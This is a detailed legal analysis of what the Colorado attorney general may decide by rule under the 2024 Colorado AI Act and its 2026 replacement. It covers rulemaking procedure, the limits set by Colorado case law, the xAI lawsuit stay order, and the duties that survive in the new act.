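# What the Colorado Attorney General May Decide by Rule Under the Colorado AI Act

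## The Colorado AI Act and the legal force of a rule

The Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205, the 2024 act) is a state law on using artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans and similar matters. It let Colorado's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, make binding rules for the companies it covered. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had adopted none when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the 2024 act "never implemented."

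The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (the 2026 act), rewrites the same part of the state code, effective 1 January 2027. Its grant of rulemaking power now governs, and some rules are due before that date, according to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published draft rules in August 2026. The scope of either grant depends on both its wording and general Colorado law about what a rule is and how far its legal force extends.

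### What the 2024 act asked of companies

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, an AI system was "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers, who built or substantially modified AI systems, and deployers, who used high-risk ones, had to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait.

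A developer had to give deployers documentation that summarized the training data at a high level and described the system's known limitations, how the developer had evaluated it for discrimination before release, and how people should use and monitor it. The developer also had to post a public statement about its high-risk systems. If the developer learned that one of these systems had probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers.

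Deployers had the heavier duties. They had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a published framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within ninety days of a substantial modification. Before a decision, they had to tell people that an AI system would play a part in it. If the decision was adverse, they had to give the person the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees was exempt from the program, the assessments and a website statement if it met several other conditions, including not training the system on its own data.

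Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, but the act gave private individuals no right to sue over one. Many of its terms, such as "reasonable care" and "high-level summaries", were loose, and the legislature listed six areas in which the attorney general could add detail by rule.

### Statutes, rules, guidance and promises

The legislature makes statutes, and an agency can make a rule only if a statute lets it. COPRRR's *How Rulemaking Works*, an explainer from the state office that oversees regulatory reform, describes a regulation as an agency's action in "implementing, interpreting, applying or enforcing a statute". A valid rule binds the companies it covers, but it is subordinate to the statute, and the legislature can delete it.

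Guidance does not have the legal force of a rule. Section 24-4-103 of the Colorado code, the state's main provision on rulemaking, exempts interpretative rules and general statements of policy from its procedures if they are "not meant to be binding as rules" (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 24-4-103*). An attorney general can therefore publish an interpretation of the law quickly, without a hearing. A company that ignores the interpretation takes a risk, since it now knows what the enforcer thinks, but the state still has to prove a violation of the statute or of a binding rule.

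A promise about enforcement is weaker still. After a federal lawsuit challenged the 2024 act, Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it in the summer of 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's client note *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The promise had considerable practical effect because nobody else could enforce the act, but it only stated one official's intentions and did not change the law.

The issue came up again that autumn, when the attorney general's office sent a letter with a revised draft of the new rules. The letter said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. He wanted the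 office to write the policy into the rules if it could not delay the compliance date. The Chamber has an obvious interest in lighter enforcement, but it is right on the legal point, because the office can change a policy in a letter by sending another letter but needs a new rulemaking to amend a rule.

### The older general power

The attorney general may also have had rulemaking authority from a source other than the 2024 grant. Both AI acts are in part 17 of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, a 1969 statute against deceptive business practices. Section 6-1-108(1) of that statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-108*, lets the attorney general "promulgate such rules as may be necessary to administer" the article of the code that contains part 17.

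The clause comes at the end of a long sentence about investigations. The sentence first requires the attorney general or a district attorney to have "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has engaged in a deceptive trade practice, then lists the powers to issue subpoenas, hold hearings and make rules. The Colorado General Assembly added this condition in 2017. Read literally, it applies to the whole list, so the power to make rules arises only once there is a suspect. That would be an odd limit on a general rulemaking power, and it may well be a drafting accident.

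The attorney general's office, formally the Department of Law, reads the clause more broadly. Its *Colorado Attorney General Investigative Hearings*, which explains an earlier set of rules, quotes the condition when discussing subpoenas but omits it when discussing rules. Those rules covered who may conduct investigative hearings, who may attend and how far the proceedings stay confidential. They would fit section 6-1-108(1) on either reading, or nearly so, but rules that set standing duties for every company using a certain technology would fit only on the broader reading.

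### From draft to binding rule

Section 24-4-103 is part of the state's Administrative Procedure Act (the state APA), which governs how Colorado agencies make rules. An agency must seek out a representative group of people with a stake in the subject, and may do so before it proposes a rule. For the 2026 act, the office began with the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), a list of questions on which it took informal comments until 13 July.

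The formal process starts with a notice in the Colorado Register, the official journal of rulemaking, at least twenty days before a public hearing. The notice must give the time and place of the hearing, the legal authority for the rule, and either the proposed text or the issues involved. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October and cited five provisions as authority: section 6-1-108(1), the 2024 grant, and three provisions of the 2026 act.

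Within five days of publication, anyone may also ask the Department of Regulatory Agencies to require a cost-benefit analysis. If the department agrees, the rulemaking agency must finish the analysis at least ten days before the hearing and include at least two alternatives to its rule. The agency cannot adopt the rule without the analysis, but a poor analysis does not block adoption if the agency made a good-faith effort.

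The agency must also release a statement of the rule's basis, specific statutory authority and purpose at least five days before the hearing. The "specific" requirement helps anyone who doubts the agency's power because the agency must name a source for it, though not very precisely. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the statement for the AI rules, lists the office's authorities together and then describes each draft rule's purpose separately, so readers have to work out which authority supports which rule.

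Next, interested people may submit written data, views or arguments, and may speak at the hearing unless the agency considers oral presentation unnecessary. The agency must consider everything submitted and base the rule on the record. It has 180 days from the last hearing to adopt a rule or end the proceeding. Counted from 26 October 2026, that period ends on 24 April 2027, well past the deadline in the 2026 act. The final text may differ from the draft but must stay within the subject matter of the notice.

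Before issuing a rule, an agency must submit it to the attorney general for an opinion on its constitutionality and legality. A rule issued without this step is void. The opinion is an outside check for most agencies, but under the Colorado AI Act the attorney general both writes the rule and reviews it. Public.Law's text of the section contains no separate procedure for that situation.

The agency files the adopted rule and the opinion with the secretary of state within twenty days of adoption. The rule takes effect twenty days after publication, or later if its text says so, so a rule meant to take effect on 1 January 2027 must be published in the register by 12 December 2026. An agency can act faster by adopting an emergency rule without the usual hearing if it finds immediate adoption "imperatively necessary", for instance to comply with a state law, but such a rule lasts at most 120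 days unless the agency completes the ordinary process.

The legislature reviews the rule last. The agency must send the rule to the Office of Legislative Legal Services, the legislature's own lawyers, within twenty days of the attorney general's opinion, or the rule is void. These lawyers check whether the rule is within the agency's power and report to a legislative committee, which can introduce a bill to strike all or part of it. For rules made by the attorney general, this is the first legal review by anyone outside the attorney general's office.

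New rules also expire unless the legislature passes a bill to keep them. A rule adopted between 1 November and the following 31 October expires on the 15 May after that period ends, so an AI rule adopted in December 2026 would expire on 15 May 2028. A bill that keeps a rule does not count as approval of it, and no one can use the bill in court as evidence of what the legislature intended. If the legislature lets a rule expire because it thinks the agency lacked authority, the agency cannot simply issue it again.

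### What makes a rule invalid

Under the state Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may adopt a rule only if the record shows a need for it, a statute authorizes it, its text is as clear as practicable, it does not conflict with other law, and the agency has explained any overlap with other regulations. A rule is also invalid if the agency did not substantially follow the Act's rulemaking procedure, but a challenger must sue on that ground within thirty days after the rule takes effect.

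A rule that conflicts with a statute is void. Whether the agency had authority to make the rule is a separate test. A rule is not within an agency's power "merely because" it contradicts nothing in the statute, so the agency must point to a grant of authority and cannot treat the legislature's silence as permission.

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Gessler v. Colorado Common Cause* (2014) shows how strictly the court can apply the conflict test. Colorado's constitution treats a group campaigning on a ballot question as an "issue committee" once it has raised or spent more than $200, and a statute requires such committees to report their money. In 2010 a federal appeals court held these requirements unconstitutional as applied to a neighborhood group that had raised about $2,240 and spent about $1,990 to fight an annexation, but it declined to set a general threshold. Scott Gessler, then Colorado's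 secretary of state, issued a rule that raised the threshold to $5,000 and excused committees from reporting money raised or spent before they reached it. Two watchdog groups sued to challenge the rule.

Gessler had broad rulemaking authority. The constitution required him to make such rules "as may be necessary to administer and enforce" its campaign finance article, language close to that of the 2024 act and of section 6-1-108(1). The court still set his rule aside because the $5,000 threshold conflicted with the constitution's $200 threshold, and the reporting exemption conflicted with a statute that contained no such exemption. Either conflict would have been enough to invalidate the rule. The court observed in a footnote that even a $201 threshold would have failed. It accepted that judges may defer to an agency's reading of its own statute, but not when that reading is contrary to law.

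Two justices dissented in part. Justice Eid argued that the federal ruling bound the secretary and required him to depart from $200 for small committees, and that the majority had left him only case-by-case decisions after the fact. Justice Hood thought Gessler's reading of the federal ruling was reasonable. Both disagreed with the majority about how much of the $200 threshold the federal court had left in force, but neither defended a general power to rewrite plain text.

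The majority also cited *Sanger v. Dennis*, a 2006 decision of the Colorado Court of Appeals, in which the offending rule defined "member" to require yearly written consent, a condition found nowhere in the constitutional text. Adding a condition is the more likely mistake for an agency trying to give a new AI law substance.

On this reasoning, a rule under the 2024 act could not have changed the fifty-employee threshold to fifty-one or excused deployers from the annual impact assessment. The reasoning applies less clearly to the act's looser terms, because *Gessler* concerned language that the court found unambiguous. The attorney general could probably have specified what a "high-level summary" of training data must contain. A rule requiring developers to hand over the data itself would have been much harder to defend, since the legislature had asked only for summaries.

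## The six areas the 2024 act opened to rules

Section 6-1-1707 of the 2024 act let the attorney general make rules "as necessary for the purpose of implementing and enforcing" the act, "including" rules on six subjects. The Colorado General Assembly's enrolled text lists these as (a) developer documentation, (b) notices and disclosures, (c) risk management programs, (d) impact assessments, (e) the rebuttable presumptions of reasonable care and (f) the affirmative defense. Because the section used the word "may", the attorney general could lawfully have made rules on all six or on none. Each item cites other sections of the act, and its scope depends on those sections.

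### Documentation and notices

Item (a) covered the documents that developers had to give deployers under section 6-1-1702(2). These included training-data summaries, evaluation records, a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, and an explanation of how the developer had checked its data sources for bias. Two catch-all clauses also required "all other information necessary" for the deployer to meet its own duties, and any further documentation "reasonably necessary" for understanding the outputs and monitoring the system for discrimination. A developer and its deployers could easily disagree about whether error rates by age group were "necessary", and a rule could have settled the question.

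Such a rule could not have overridden subsection (6), which let developers withhold trade secrets, information protected by other law, and anything that would create a security risk to the developer. It also could not have required a developer to generate these documents for a system that only the developer used, because the act required them only if the developer supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer.

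Item (b) covered the "contents of and requirements for" notices and disclosures under seven provisions. Several concerned disclosures to the attorney general, who received reports of discrimination and could demand a developer's documentation or a deployer's risk policy, assessments and records. The others concerned disclosures to the public. These included the notices before and after a decision, the deployer's website statement, and a notice under section 6-1-1704 telling people that they were interacting with an AI system. Section 6-1-1704 applied to any AI system meant to interact with consumers, even if it was not high-risk, unless it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they were interacting with AI.

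The act already let the attorney general prescribe the "form and manner" of the reports and documents sent to the office, so for these, item (b) mainly added power over their contents. For notices about decisions, the act itself set many of the requirements. A deployer had to write in plain language, in every language it ordinarily used for contracts and similar information, and in a format accessible to people with disabilities. After an adverse decision, it had to explain how and how much the system had contributed, what type of data the system had processed, and where the data came from. The act did not specify how precise the explanation had to be. Without a rule, a deployer might have complied by writing "Your score contributed to our decision." A rule could have required it to name the factors that lowered the score.

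Item (b) did not cover appeals or the correction of wrong data, because neither is a notice or a disclosure. To set a deadline for appeals or define when human review was "technically feasible", the attorney general would have had to rely on the general wording at the start of section 6-1-1707.

### Risk programs and impact assessments

Under item (c), the attorney general could make rules on the "content and requirements" of a deployer's risk management program. The act required the program to identify the principles, processes and personnel the deployer used to find and reduce risks of discrimination. The deployer also had to review the program regularly. A rule could have specified how often to review it, or which records a deployer had to keep.

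The program also had to be reasonable given a risk management framework, the deployer's size and complexity, the nature and scope of its AI systems, and the sensitivity and volume of the data. A rule prescribing the same program for a regional landlord and a national employer would have ignored these required factors. The act also allowed one program to cover several systems, so a rule could not have required a separate program for each.

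Item (d), on impact assessments, gave the clearest opening for new content. The act listed seven subjects that an assessment had to cover "at a minimum":

- the system's purpose, uses and benefits
- any foreseeable risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them
- the categories of input data, and the outputs
- any data the deployer had used to customize the system
- the metrics for judging performance
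- the transparency measures
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment

Because the list of subjects was introduced by "at a minimum", a rule could probably have added an eighth, such as a comparison of approval rates across groups. But the deployer had to include only what it reasonably knew or had available. A rule requiring deployers to report data that only the vendor held would have removed a limit that the Colorado General Assembly had added to the original bill.

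The act also let one assessment cover a comparable set of systems, and accepted an assessment done under another law if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". The attorney general could usefully have specified by rule which existing assessments were similar enough, but could not have excluded all of them.

### The presumptions of reasonable care

Items (a) to (d) concerned the details of existing duties, and item (e) concerned the legal protection a company gained by performing them. If the attorney general sued a developer that had "complied with this section and any additional requirements or obligations" in the attorney general's rules, the court had to presume that the developer had used reasonable care. Section 6-1-1703 gave deployers a matching presumption.

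With no rules in place, a company earned the presumption by following the relevant section of the act. A rule could have made the presumption harder to earn, for example by requiring a developer to have a yearly outside audit, which the act did not require. A developer that followed section 6-1-1702 but skipped the audit would then have lost the presumption, though the attorney general would still have had to show a lack of reasonable care to win the case. A company that earned the presumption could still lose if the attorney general proved carelessness by other evidence.

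The presumptions came to depend on rules during the bill's passage. The original bill based both presumptions on the statute alone, and so did an early committee amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024). A floor amendment, the General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), added item (e) with the rest of the list. According to Plural Policy's *SB24 205* (2024), the Senate passed the amended bill on second reading on 2 May 2024, about three weeks after its introduction. The enacted version gave the attorney general, the only official who could sue under the act, some control over how easily defendants could protect themselves.

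A rule requiring outside audits would have been easier to defend than most against the objection that an agency may not add conditions to a statute, because the legislature had expressly provided for "additional requirements". But a company had to comply with both the section and the rules, so a rule could not have given the presumption to a company that skipped its statutory duties. It would also have been risky to deny qualifying small deployers the presumption unless they completed an impact assessment. The act excused them from those assessments, and such a rule would have taken back much of that exemption.

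It is less clear whether breaking a rule made only under item (e) would itself have been illegal. The act treated a violation of "the requirements established in this part 17" as an unfair trade practice. A condition attached only to the presumption does not look like such a requirement, so a company could perhaps have declined the audit and defended itself in court without the presumption. But the presumption clauses mention "obligations" as well as requirements, which suggests that the legislature expected some rules to bind companies directly.

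### The affirmative defense and its frameworks

The affirmative defense in section 6-1-1706(3) let a company that had broken the act escape liability if it proved two things. First, it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it encouraged from deployers or users, adversarial testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), or internal review. A company that first learned of the problem from the attorney general's letter would not have qualified. Second, it was "otherwise in compliance" with a risk management framework.

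The act named two frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary federal guidance, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. For judging whether a deployer's risk program was reasonable, the act listed NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 "or" another recognized framework. But the first option for the defense was NIST "and" ISO/IEC 42001. A deployer could therefore build an acceptable program around the NIST framework alone and still not meet the first option for the defense.

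This may have been a drafting error, since the original bill named only NIST in both places and the legislature added the ISO standard later. Even so, a rule that read "and" as "or" would have contradicted the act's plain text.

A company that did not follow both named frameworks could instead comply with another nationally or internationally recognized framework whose standards were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the act's requirements, or with any framework the attorney general designated. The same alternatives were available for the risk program.

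Item (f) covered the requirements for the defense, including the process by which the attorney general would "recognize" other nationally or internationally recognized frameworks. This differed from the power to designate:

| | Recognition | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Item (f) of the rulemaking section | The provisions on risk programs and the defense |
| Eligible frameworks | Those with national or international recognition | Any risk management framework for AI systems |
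| Legal test | At least substantially equivalent to the act | The attorney general's discretion |
| Procedure | A process set by rule | None stated, but publication required for the defense |

The designation power was the broader of the two, and its text did not require a rulemaking. The attorney general could apparently have solved the "and" problem without amending the statute by designating the NIST framework alone, though an opponent could have objected that this made the legislature's pairing pointless.

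A recognition process would mainly have given companies certainty before a lawsuit. The equivalence clause does not mention the attorney general's approval, so without a rule a company could have argued in court that its framework was good enough. A rule offering optional advance recognition would have fitted easily within item (f). A rule making recognition compulsory would have been more doubtful because it would have prevented companies from making that argument, although the words "will recognize" give it some support.

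Under item (f), a rule could also have explained what it meant to be "in compliance" with NIST's framework, which doesn't define a passing standard. The act set no deadline for curing a violation, although the original bill had allowed sixty days and required notice to the attorney general with evidence that the company had mitigated any harm. The attorney general could have relied on the power to set "requirements" for the defense to restore a deadline by rule, but a challenger would have pointed out that the legislature had dropped that condition.

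### Was the list complete?

The six items left out some of the act's duties, most notably the developer's public statement. Section 6-1-1702(4) required a developer to summarize, on its website or in a public inventory of uses, the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed the risks of discrimination. Item (b) cited subsections (5) and (7) but not (4), although it did cite the deployer's equivalent website statement. Whether the attorney general could have made rules about the developer's statement depends on whether the word "including" made the list of six items exhaustive.

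On the broader reading, the opening words granted the power to make rules, and the six items were examples. A rule on what the statement had to contain would then have been valid if it was necessary for implementing the act. On the narrower reading, the attorney general could make rules only on the six items and could have offered only nonbinding guidance on the statement.

In *Fleury v. IntraWest Winter Park Operations Corp* (2016), the Colorado Supreme Court expressly left open, in a footnote, whether the word "including" made a statutory list exclusive. An avalanche had killed a skier inside the Winter Park resort, and his widow sued. A statute barred claims for injuries from the "inherent dangers and risks of skiing", which it defined as dangers that are part of the sport, "including" a list that did not mention avalanches. The state court of appeals held that the list was illustrative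 because "including" is "a word of extension or enlargement". The supreme court affirmed on another ground, holding that an avalanche was a change in "snow conditions", which were on the list.

Justice Márquez, joined by Justice Gabriel, did address the word in dissent. She accepted that Colorado courts ordinarily read "including" expansively, citing the court's 2001 decision in *Preston v. Dupont*. But she thought the ski statute was different because its other definitions used phrases such as "including but not limited to", which implied that a bare "including" meant something narrower. She also relied on a sponsor's statement to a House committee that legislators had struck "but not limited to" from this definition to narrow it slightly.

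Neither reason applies to the 2024 act. The act uses "including" many times and never adds "but not limited to", so it does not contrast the two phrasings. Its drafting history also differs. The original bill contained only the general grant, and the legislature kept that wording when it added the six items. The broader reading is therefore the better one here, even under the dissent's method.

There is still a respectable case for the narrower reading. Colorado law presumes that "the entire statute is intended to be effective" (as reproduced by Justia), and a list that merely repeats a general power seems to have no effect. The cross-references are also precise. They include the deployer's website statement but not the developer's, and the legislature may have intended that omission.

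The list would still have had some effect under the broader reading. Without items (e) and (f), a court might well have doubted that a general power to implement the act let an agency tighten a presumption or regulate a defense. The broader reading therefore looks stronger, but no Colorado court has ruled on this list.

Item (e) makes the dispute over the developer's statement somewhat less important. The presumption required compliance with the whole of section 6-1-1702, including the duty to publish the statement, and with any additional requirements set by rule. So even on the narrower reading, the attorney general could probably have made a fuller public statement a condition of the presumption. Neither reading would have let a rule remove the choice between a website and a public inventory.

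### What no rule could change

On either reading of the grant, the attorney general could not change some parts of the act by rule. The most important were the definitions, because they determined who had duties. For instance, the committee amendment had counted decisions about sentencing, parole, and essential utilities such as electricity and water as consequential. The enacted definition omitted both categories, and a rule could not have restored them. On the broader reading, a rule might have explained how the definition of "substantial factor" applied to a common product, as long as it did not change what the definition covered.

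The act also fixed the exemptions. Besides small deployers, they covered certain systems approved by federal agencies, insurers subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms, and banks whose AI systems were supervised strictly enough. A company relying on one of the exemptions in section 6-1-1705 had to prove that it qualified, and a rule could not have shifted that burden to the state.

A rule also could not have opened enforcement to private individuals, or to the district attorneys who shared the power in the original bill. The act placed the burden of proving the affirmative defense on the company. The presumptions and the defense applied only in the attorney general's own lawsuits, and no rule could have extended them to claims under other laws.

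### A lender with a credit-scoring system

Suppose that an online lender with 200 employees, which is not a bank, buys a credit-scoring system and refuses loans to Colorado residents who score below a cutoff. The 2024 act would have covered it. Lending was one of the listed services, and a score used as a basis for the decision was a "substantial factor". The lender's duties would have divided as follows:

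| Duty | Set by statute | Open to rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care | The duty and the presumption | Further conditions for the presumption (e) |
| Obtain the vendor's documentation | The vendor's duty to supply it; trade-secret protection | Format and detail (a) |
| Run a risk program | The duty and the factors that make a program reasonable | Contents and review schedule (c) |
| Assess the system's impact | Yearly timing and seven minimum subjects | Further subjects and detail (d) |
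| Review the system yearly for discrimination | The duty and its timing | Method, but probably only under the general words |
| Notify applicants before a decision | Timing, plain language and basic contents | Detail of the contents (b) |
| Explain a refusal | Principal reasons, the system's role and the data's type and source | Precision of the explanation (b) |
| Allow correction and appeal | Both opportunities; human review where feasible | Procedure, but probably only under the general words |
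| Publish a website statement | The duty and its three subjects | Detail of the contents (b) |
| Report discovered discrimination | The duty and the ninety-day limit | Form and contents (b) |

Suppose the lender's yearly review shows that the score unlawfully disadvantages older applicants. The lender would have had ninety days to tell the attorney general. If it corrected the problem and could prove compliance with both NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an acceptable alternative, it would have had a complete defense to the attorney general's suit. The lender could not have used that defense or the presumption against an applicant who sued under a separate age-discrimination law.

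If the lender had had 40 employees instead of 200, it could have used the small-deployer exemption, provided it kept to the vendor's disclosed uses and met the other conditions. It would still have owed each rejected applicant an explanation, and a rule under item (b) could have set stricter requirements for that explanation.

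## Why no rules followed, and the new grant of May 2026

The attorney general's office began asking for ideas about rules four months after Polis signed the 2024 act. It never got past informal consultation, because Weiser wanted the legislature to revise the act first.

### Waiting for the legislature

Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it. In June 2024 he, Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's principal sponsor, sent a joint letter promising "a process to revise the new law". *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2024), a speech Weiser gave that September, lists the letter's aims. The three men wanted the act to focus on developers rather than deployers, and to rely on investigation after the fact instead of duties to disclose. Rules on deployers' notices or impact assessments would therefore have added detail to duties they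 hoped to cut back.

On the day of the speech, 17 September, the office opened a comment period that ran until 30 December, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Colorado Anti-Discrimination in AI law* (2024). The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado's Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024) lists the questions. Many followed the six areas. For instance, the office asked what additional requirements should earn a company the presumption of reasonable care and which risk frameworks it should designate. It also asked how rules could clarify "high-risk" and "substantial factor", two definitions that are not among the six areas, and it quoted only the general words of the grant. The office seems to have favored the broader reading, in which the six items were examples, though its questions did not commit it to that reading.

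The paper's summary of the affirmative defense names the NIST framework but omits ISO/IEC 42001, so the office itself seems to have overlooked that the act joins the two with "and".

Industry groups wanted the attorney general to have less rulemaking power. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, proposed that a company meeting the statute's own requirements should satisfy its duty of care outright. The attorney general could still have made rules to implement the act, but not rules adding substantive requirements. The groups argued, without citing a case, that an open-ended power to add requirements could be unconstitutional under Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far the legislature may delegate its lawmaking power. The objection was strongest against item (e), which did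 not say what the "additional requirements" for the presumption might be, although any addition still had to be necessary for implementing the act.

The legislative Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force could not settle the scope of the attorney general's rulemaking. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted proposed changes by how hard agreement would be and put this issue in the hardest group, along with the duty of care and the small-business exemption. The report made no substantive recommendation on any of them.

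Weiser had told reporters that rulemaking would follow any changes lawmakers made in 2025, according to Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025). In his May 2025 testimony, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, he called the pending repair bill inadequate and recommended a delay if legislators could not improve it in time.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the start of the duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and did not amend the rulemaking section. The attorney general therefore had the same power as before but a better reason not to use it, since the legislature would meet again before the duties began. Companies preparing for June had only the statute's loose terms to work from, but they did not spend money complying with detailed rules for duties that the legislature was about to repeal.

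### The xAI case and the order of 27 April

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force developers to promote the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act's definition of discrimination exempted uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

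The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the act pressed companies to adjust their systems by demographic group. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the president's December 2025 executive order. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed the government to join the same day. Federal law gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case once the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance.

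Also on 24 April, the parties asked the court to pause the case. According to the joint motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, the attorney general did not intend to make rules for the act or any replacement until the legislative session ended, or to enforce either law until the rulemaking was over.

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a revised version of the motion on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) creates this sequence:

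1. The attorney general finally adopts rules implementing the 2024 act or a law that replaces or amends it.
2. Within 28 days, xAI files a motion for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. If necessary, it also amends its complaint.
3. The court rules on the motion. The order sets no deadline for the ruling.
4. The protected period ends 14 days after the ruling. The attorney general may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations up to and including that day.

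The order goes further than the attorney general's stated intentions because it binds him and lasts beyond the end of the rulemaking. Even after the protected period ends, he cannot take action over violations that occurred during it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) interprets the order the same way. The order's wording does not limit the protection to xAI, and the protection also covers replacement legislation from the same session, which means the 2026 act. Chung did not consider whether the 2024 act was constitutional. He granted the pause because it would save the parties money, served the public interest and had xAI's agreement.

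The 28 days start when the attorney general's office adopts the rules, even if the rules take effect later. If the office adopts them on 1 January 2027, the last day the 2026 act allows, xAI will have until 29 January to file. By then the new duties will have been in force for four weeks, and the attorney general will still have to wait for a ruling and then another two weeks. The order has no provision for what happens if xAI never files.

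The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November, shows no injunction motion. Its last entries, from 2 October, concern a lawyer's withdrawal. The rules were still an interim draft when Crenshaw commented on them on 26 October, so the 28 days had not begun by then. xAI will probably need to rewrite much of its complaint before it files, because the legislature has since dropped the duty at the center of it.

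### What the 2026 act lets the attorney general decide

The 2026 act imposes no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though companies remain liable under existing discrimination law. Its duties mostly concern information and reconsideration for people harmed by a decision. They apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The act gives the attorney general rulemaking power in three provisions, two of which require rules.

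Section 6-1-1704(4) concerns what a deployer must tell someone after an adverse outcome, such as a refused loan or a lost job. Within thirty days the deployer has to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and offer a simple way to ask for more. The further information includes the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The attorney general "shall adopt rules to clarify and implement" these requirements by 1 January 2027. The rules may include four things:

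- the content of disclosures about personal data
- guidance or examples for particular sectors
- standards for describing the technology's role in a way that consumers can understand
- guidance on how the disclosures fit with notices that other state or federal laws require

The words "as appropriate" make each item optional, but the attorney general must adopt rules of some kind. The legislature said it wanted rules because the right content and format may differ between, say, lending and education.

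Section 6-1-1705(3) sets the same deadline for rules on consumer rights. After an adverse outcome, a person may ask how to obtain and correct the personal data behind the decision, and may ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision. The deployer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The subsection does not list subjects for the rules, so the attorney general can choose which of the section's requirements need explanation. The limits on the rights still apply; for instance, the section does not require a deployer to correct an opinion, a prediction or a score, and a rule could not add that duty.

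The act sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and companies' duties begin on 1 January whether or not the rules are ready. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

Under the permissive power in section 6-1-1706(5), the attorney general "may adopt rules as necessary to implement and clarify" the whole of part 17, and may also clarify how the definition of "materially influence" applies, using "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". For any rule under part 17, the office must involve consumer advocates, developers, deployers and sector regulators, take written comments, and hold at least one public hearing. Once in force, these requirements probably prevent the office from adopting emergency rules without a hearing.

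### What survived from the six areas

Of the six subjects on the 2024 list, two kept their underlying duties in a recognizable form:

| 2024 subject | What the 2026 act contains | Power to make rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer documentation | A shorter list, without records of testing for discrimination | Permissive |
| Notices and disclosures | Notice that a deployer uses ADMT, and disclosure after an adverse outcome | Mandatory for the disclosure, permissive for the notice |
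| Risk management programs | No such duty | None |
| Impact assessments | No such duty | None |
| Presumptions of reasonable care | No duty of care to which they could apply | None |
| Affirmative defense | A sixty-day period to cure some violations, until 2030 | Permissive, over the cure period |

The Attorney General cannot use the general power in section 6-1-1706(5) to restore duties that the 2026 act left out. A rule requiring annual impact assessments, for example, would have nothing in the act to implement or clarify. The act also omits the earlier exemption for deployers with fewer than fifty employees, and under the reasoning in *Gessler* a rule could not restore it.

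The 2026 act also requires less on the subjects it keeps. Developers and deployers no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general or publish statements about high-risk systems. After an adverse decision, a deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in it, but the act does not mention the "principal reasons" that the 2024 act required.

The attorney general gained authority in other areas. The office must now make rules on correction and human review, neither of which was on the 2024 list. The new general power has no list, so the old argument about whether "including" made the list exhaustive no longer applies.

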